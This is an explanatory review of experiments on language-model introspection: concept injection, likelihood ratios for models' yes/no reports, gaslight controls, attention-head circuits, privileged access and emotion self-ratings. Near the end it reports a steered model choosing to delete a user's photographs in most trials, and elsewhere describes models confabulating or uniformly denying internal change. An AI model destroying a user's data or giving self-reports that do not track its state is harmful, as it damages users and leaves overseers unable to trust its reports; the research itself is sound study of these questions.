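The model failed in several ways. When the injection was weak, it usually answered that it detected nothing. Strong injections could make it ramble about the concept or write nonsense. After an injection of "ocean", one answer denied any injected thought and went on, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," much as a man might shout that he isn't angry.

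Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its own state meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy**: the description is true.
- **Grounding**: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because its makers trained it to is accurate, but its answer isn't grounded.
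- **Internality**: the state affects the description inside the network, not through words that the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation**: the network registers *that* it is in the state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

The first three criteria are roughly what Armstrong's inner sense requires. The fourth is the hardest to establish. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, a question it had to answer before it could name the thought. He also checked that the injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. He accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

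Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the two faces. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and the model then said it was an accident. But when he also injected the bread vector into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. The model seems to have checked the word against a record of its earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered.

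### What a "yes" is worth, and what a "no" is worth

We can judge how much to trust these answers by their *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely an answer is with an injection than without one. For "yes", this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For "no", it is the share of injected trials that get a "no" divided by the share of control trials that do.

Lindsey's hit rate was about 0.20. His controls produced no false alarms, but we can't conclude that the false-alarm rate is zero. If it were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials. If we cautiously assume 3%, the likelihood ratio for "yes" is 0.20 ÷ 0.03, or about 6.7. The ratio for "no" is 0.80 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.82. An answer with a ratio of 1 would not be evidence either way.

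To use the ratios, we also need to know how likely an injection was before we asked:

| Chance of an injection before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 45% |
| 10% | 43% | 8% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.8% |

A "yes" greatly raises the chance that the state is present, but a "no" hardly changes it. A "yes" could be much stronger evidence than the table suggests, because the true false-alarm rate may be far below 3%. If it were 0.1%, a "yes" would raise a 1% chance to about 67% instead of 6%. A hundred controls are too few to distinguish these two rates, and the difference matters most when the state is rare.

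The figure for "no" is also inexact, because Lindsey's unsuccessful trials include garbled answers and answers that reported the thought too late. Fewer than 80% of the injected trials therefore ended in a plain denial. If 60% did, a "no" would lower a 50% chance that a thought had been injected to 38%, which is still weak evidence.

These ratios also apply to only one question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. That ratio of 2.1 means a "yes" would raise a 50% chance of an injection only to 68%. The answer suggested awareness of the concept in only 2 of the 50 injected trials. This vaguer question is closer to what an ordinary user might ask, and a "yes" to it is much weaker evidence of an injection.

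### Something injected, or something odd?

In Lindsey's test, nothing odd happened except in the trials with an injection, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have scored as well as one that detected the injection itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to separate these two abilities by adding "gaslight" trials. Without injecting anything, they put an instruction in the text such as "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X."

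They tested the open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B because outsiders can't access the activations of the Claude models Lindsey used. Both models reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were "injected thought" and "no intervention", but they also often classified gaslight trials as injections. Those classifications alone prove little, since neither choice was right for those trials. A fairer test added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen leaned towards "no intervention".

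Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may track irregularity in general. They compare the reports with the output of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without representing anything about the network's state *as* a state. Armstrong made the same point with the red lamp that signals anger.

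Opus 4.1 sometimes named dust, though, which a detector of oddness could not do. Perhaps the network detects only that something is odd, and the dust vector then makes "dust" the most likely next word. One of Lindsey's controls fits this suggestion. When he injected random vectors, which have no known meaning, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, though only at a much higher strength. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that Opus 4.1 confabulated these words even if the detection was genuine.

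Whether detecting oddness counts as introspection depends partly on how we define the word. Lindsey allows that the model may represent only that a thought is unusual in its context. But this would be a practical problem for anyone using a model's reports to detect tampering, because an odd instruction might produce a false report. A model that made this mistake would correctly detect that something was going on but misidentify it, a little like Armstrong's frightened man who thinks he is angry.

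### Tracing the report through the network

Researchers can make progress by finding the parts of the network that produce the report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three small open models a text with ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of these words or at none, and asked the model to answer with the word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on its own earlier output.

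On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. Results varied widely around these averages. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection, so its claim that something had changed was very weak evidence that anything had.

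The researchers then looked at *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They replaced the output of selected heads with the output the same heads had given in a different run, and watched what happened to the answer. Two groups of heads mattered:

- **Gate heads**, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a change at all.
- **Router heads**, of which each model has one or two in a later layer, influence which position it names.

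In one experiment, the gate heads' output came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' output came from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In another experiment, the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, and the models answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads' output carried the location.

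So a model can contain usable information about a change and still answer that there was none. This is the kind of omission Armstrong's model allows for, and here its cause is visible. Zou and colleagues also found that the models couldn't find the position with random vectors of the same size as the concepts, which counts against the simplest threshold rule, where only the size of a change matters. They think detecting an internal change is introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so they don't accept anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. Singh and colleagues would also require evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states.

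Finding the altered part of a text may also be rather easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had the model OLMo 3 read nine sentences and say which one they had altered internally. They also trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11%). In the finished base model, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model's own answers 90%.

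The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, scoring 37% where a control scored 11%. An injection evidently leaves a trace because of how these networks are built, so a model that learns to report the trace need not have any wider ability to inspect itself. A low score at one setting doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, though, because the finished model's accuracy fell from 90% to 38% when the researchers made the injection at a slightly later layer.

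### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson thought that correct reports show awareness only if they are more accurate than an observer's guesses. Researchers now test language models for privileged access in much the same way, and some apparent cases of introspection have failed the test.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025), for example, sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. But many of the sentences described right or wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you", and the labels could have matched that difference. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched anything in the sentences, the model's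 accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always chosen the more common label. In another version of the task, a simple classifier given only the words did as well as the model. Like Nisbett and Wilson's partygoer, the model could have given the right answer without introspecting.

Binder and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did this better than a second model that had the same information about the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this to suggest that the first model can use internal information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Singh and colleagues accept that this may be privileged access, but point out that the model might be simulating its own response. Similarly, a woman can predict that she would accept a piece of cake by imagining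 someone offering it to her. She has a better basis for her prediction than her friends do, but she needn't have observed a desire for cake.

Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did. In a second paper, they set a stricter standard for introspection than Lindsey's, arguing that it requires privileged access, not just a causal link between state and report. The survey calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Song's and Binder's results are compatible, since Binder's model had special training and the tasks were very different.

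A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes this worry to Morris and Plunkett, who suggest that a model might form a parallel structure that just happens to match the state. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for signs of whether a report depends on the state. They call a report *faithful* if it is accurate and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and they count it as introspection only if it is both.

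Researchers trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden decision weights for five features, such as noise and price. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights they had inferred from its choices, as other studies have done with people. Partway through training, the model already chose well, but its reported weights correlated with the inferred ones at only 0.25. Later in training, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

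Next they compared 32 faithful models with 32 unfaithful ones that chose equally well. For each model, they measured how much each trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. This suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored information as the choices.

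The scores overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether any particular model's report is grounded. A faithful model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account for the wrong reason. The weights are also lasting preferences that the model acquired in training, so reporting them is more like knowing one's own tastes than noticing a passing thought, which is where the Cartesian view is strongest.

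### A question that changes the answer

Asking a model about its state may change that state, just as asking people whether they can feel their feet draws their attention to their feet. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* with eight open models in 100 conversations each. They trained probes to measure happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in a model's activations. To check the probes, they added the patterns the probes detect to the activations, and a separate model judged that this usually changed the tone of the replies as expected. After each reply, they asked the model being tested to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was "right now".

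The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's measurement of the reply before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive link, that measurement explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings. A measurement taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained nearly 14%. The question moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the mention of feelings did not cause the shift.

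It is doubtful that the rating is right even about the state at the moment of answering, although a Cartesian might say it could be. The rating was linked more closely to the state it was supposed to describe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model's ratings of itself also correlated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant", which is another name for the model.

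When Martorell and Bianchi changed the activations along one of the measured directions, the ratings usually shifted as expected, by one or two points. So the ratings have some grounding in Lindsey's sense, but they are a poor measure of the state that prompted the question. The researchers tested models of modest size, none near the current frontier, and gave them no chance to reason before answering. The measurement after the question also comes from the same processing step as the rating, so it may partly reflect the rating rather than the state.

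### Introspection unlike ours

These tests use human words for a model's states, such as "thought", "happy" and "pain". Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, suggest that this may be too narrow. They ask what forms introspection *could* take in any mind, whether human, animal or artificial. They define it broadly, as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. Possible forms of introspection differ in at least three ways:

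- **Direct or indirect.** A thermometer registers temperature directly, while a weather app gets it through a long chain of steps. Armstrong's inner sense is direct. Working out that you are angry from your own raised voice is indirect.
- **Conceptual or nonconceptual.** The output may be like a belief, "I am angry", or more like a sensation.
- **Flexible or inflexible.** Learning may change how the process works, or it may be as fixed as a visual illusion.

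A system also has a *repertoire*, which consists of the states it can tell apart and the ways it describes them. A system might reliably distinguish two of its states but describe both wrongly, and Kammerer and Frankish think some wrong descriptions could even be useful. People seem unable to sense how much energy each of their mental states uses, but Kammerer and Frankish imagine a creature that can, much as a computer keeps track of its memory use.

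This helps explain the experiments. In Zou and colleagues' task, the models seem to detect fairly directly which of ten words had the wrong activations, a kind of change people have no name for. Opus 4.1 described an injected thought in the vocabulary of human experience, as a "gentle intrusion" or a "whisper". It may have really detected the thought, even if it borrowed the description from people. So a model that does badly when asked how happy it is may do better at reporting some feature of its processing that no human questionnaire covers.

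The definition requires mental states, and someone may deny that a language model has any. Kammerer and Frankish reply that we could then ask the same questions about states that *function* like mental states. This is a sensible way to proceed with experiments, but it doesn't address whether the model feels anything, which is what many people most want to know.

### Claims to feel, and denials

When Lindsey injected concepts such as "appreciation" and "shutdown" into Opus 4.1, some of its answers included claims of an emotional response. He warns that his experiment can't show whether those claims are based on anything. He knew the concept was present because he had injected it, and he had control trials without it, but he had no independent evidence of a feeling and no control trials in which a feeling was known to be absent.

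Naming the concept correctly doesn't make up for this. If a model correctly reports an injected thought about justice, nobody concludes that the model is just. Similarly, a correct report of an injected thought about pain would be evidence that the model had detected the concept of pain, not that it was in pain. To use the same method to test a model's claims about its feelings, researchers would need some trials in which they knew it had a feeling and others in which they knew it didn't, and nobody knows how to arrange either.

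This matters to people who study AI welfare, the question of whether some AI systems could have experiences or interests that we ought to care about. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic has asked its models to rate their own sentiment as part of its welfare assessments, and Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that self-reports could be evidence about the states they describe. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* cites Perez and Long's paper for the point that models' self-reports are unreliable. The two points are compatible if reports can become evidence once someone has shown that they are reliable. Martorell and Bianchi similarly say that nobody should use ratings to measure a state without first showing that the ratings track the state the model was in before it was asked.

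Models' denials about their internal states are no more reliable than their positive reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a vector that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states, which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had called a "pain direction". He added it to three open models as they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and, if so, what. As a control, he showed each model only the words it had written under the vector's influence, to see how much it could infer from them.

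The models almost never named pain, and rarely more often than their own words would explain. Qwen2.5-32B named it in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe distinguished pain from sadness in the models' activations with at least 98% accuracy. The pain vector also affected the models' choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and 16% to 29% with a sadness vector.

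The models may have been right not to call this state "pain". When Ferrara had the smaller models complete the phrase "I feel", the pain vector made them write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and never a word for physical pain. But the models could also have said that *something* had changed, and they rarely did. Without any extra training, Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, whether or not Ferrara had changed anything. An answer that is the same in every case has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so when a model like this says that it feels nothing, its denial is not evidence either way about whether it feels something.

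Training can also affect what a model says about its feelings. Some of Ferrara's tests used a version of Qwen that Tagliabue and colleagues had altered to remove its trained habit of saying that an AI doesn't feel. The model's answers shifted towards a single unemotional reply, even when Ferrara had injected nothing. When Ferrara injected pain, the model still didn't name it, so the habit of denial was not the only reason it failed to report the state.

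Ferrara trained most of the models to report the injected states, including pain, and the two smaller models then did so without error on new tasks. People's introspection may stay poor because nobody can correct it, but a researcher who has set a model's state can correct every answer. But when Ferrara trained models on some states and tested them on others, the models often reported the new state as nothing or gave it the name of a similar one they had learned. A trained model's report of "pain" would reliably indicate that the vector was present, but Ferrara had taught the model to call that state pain.
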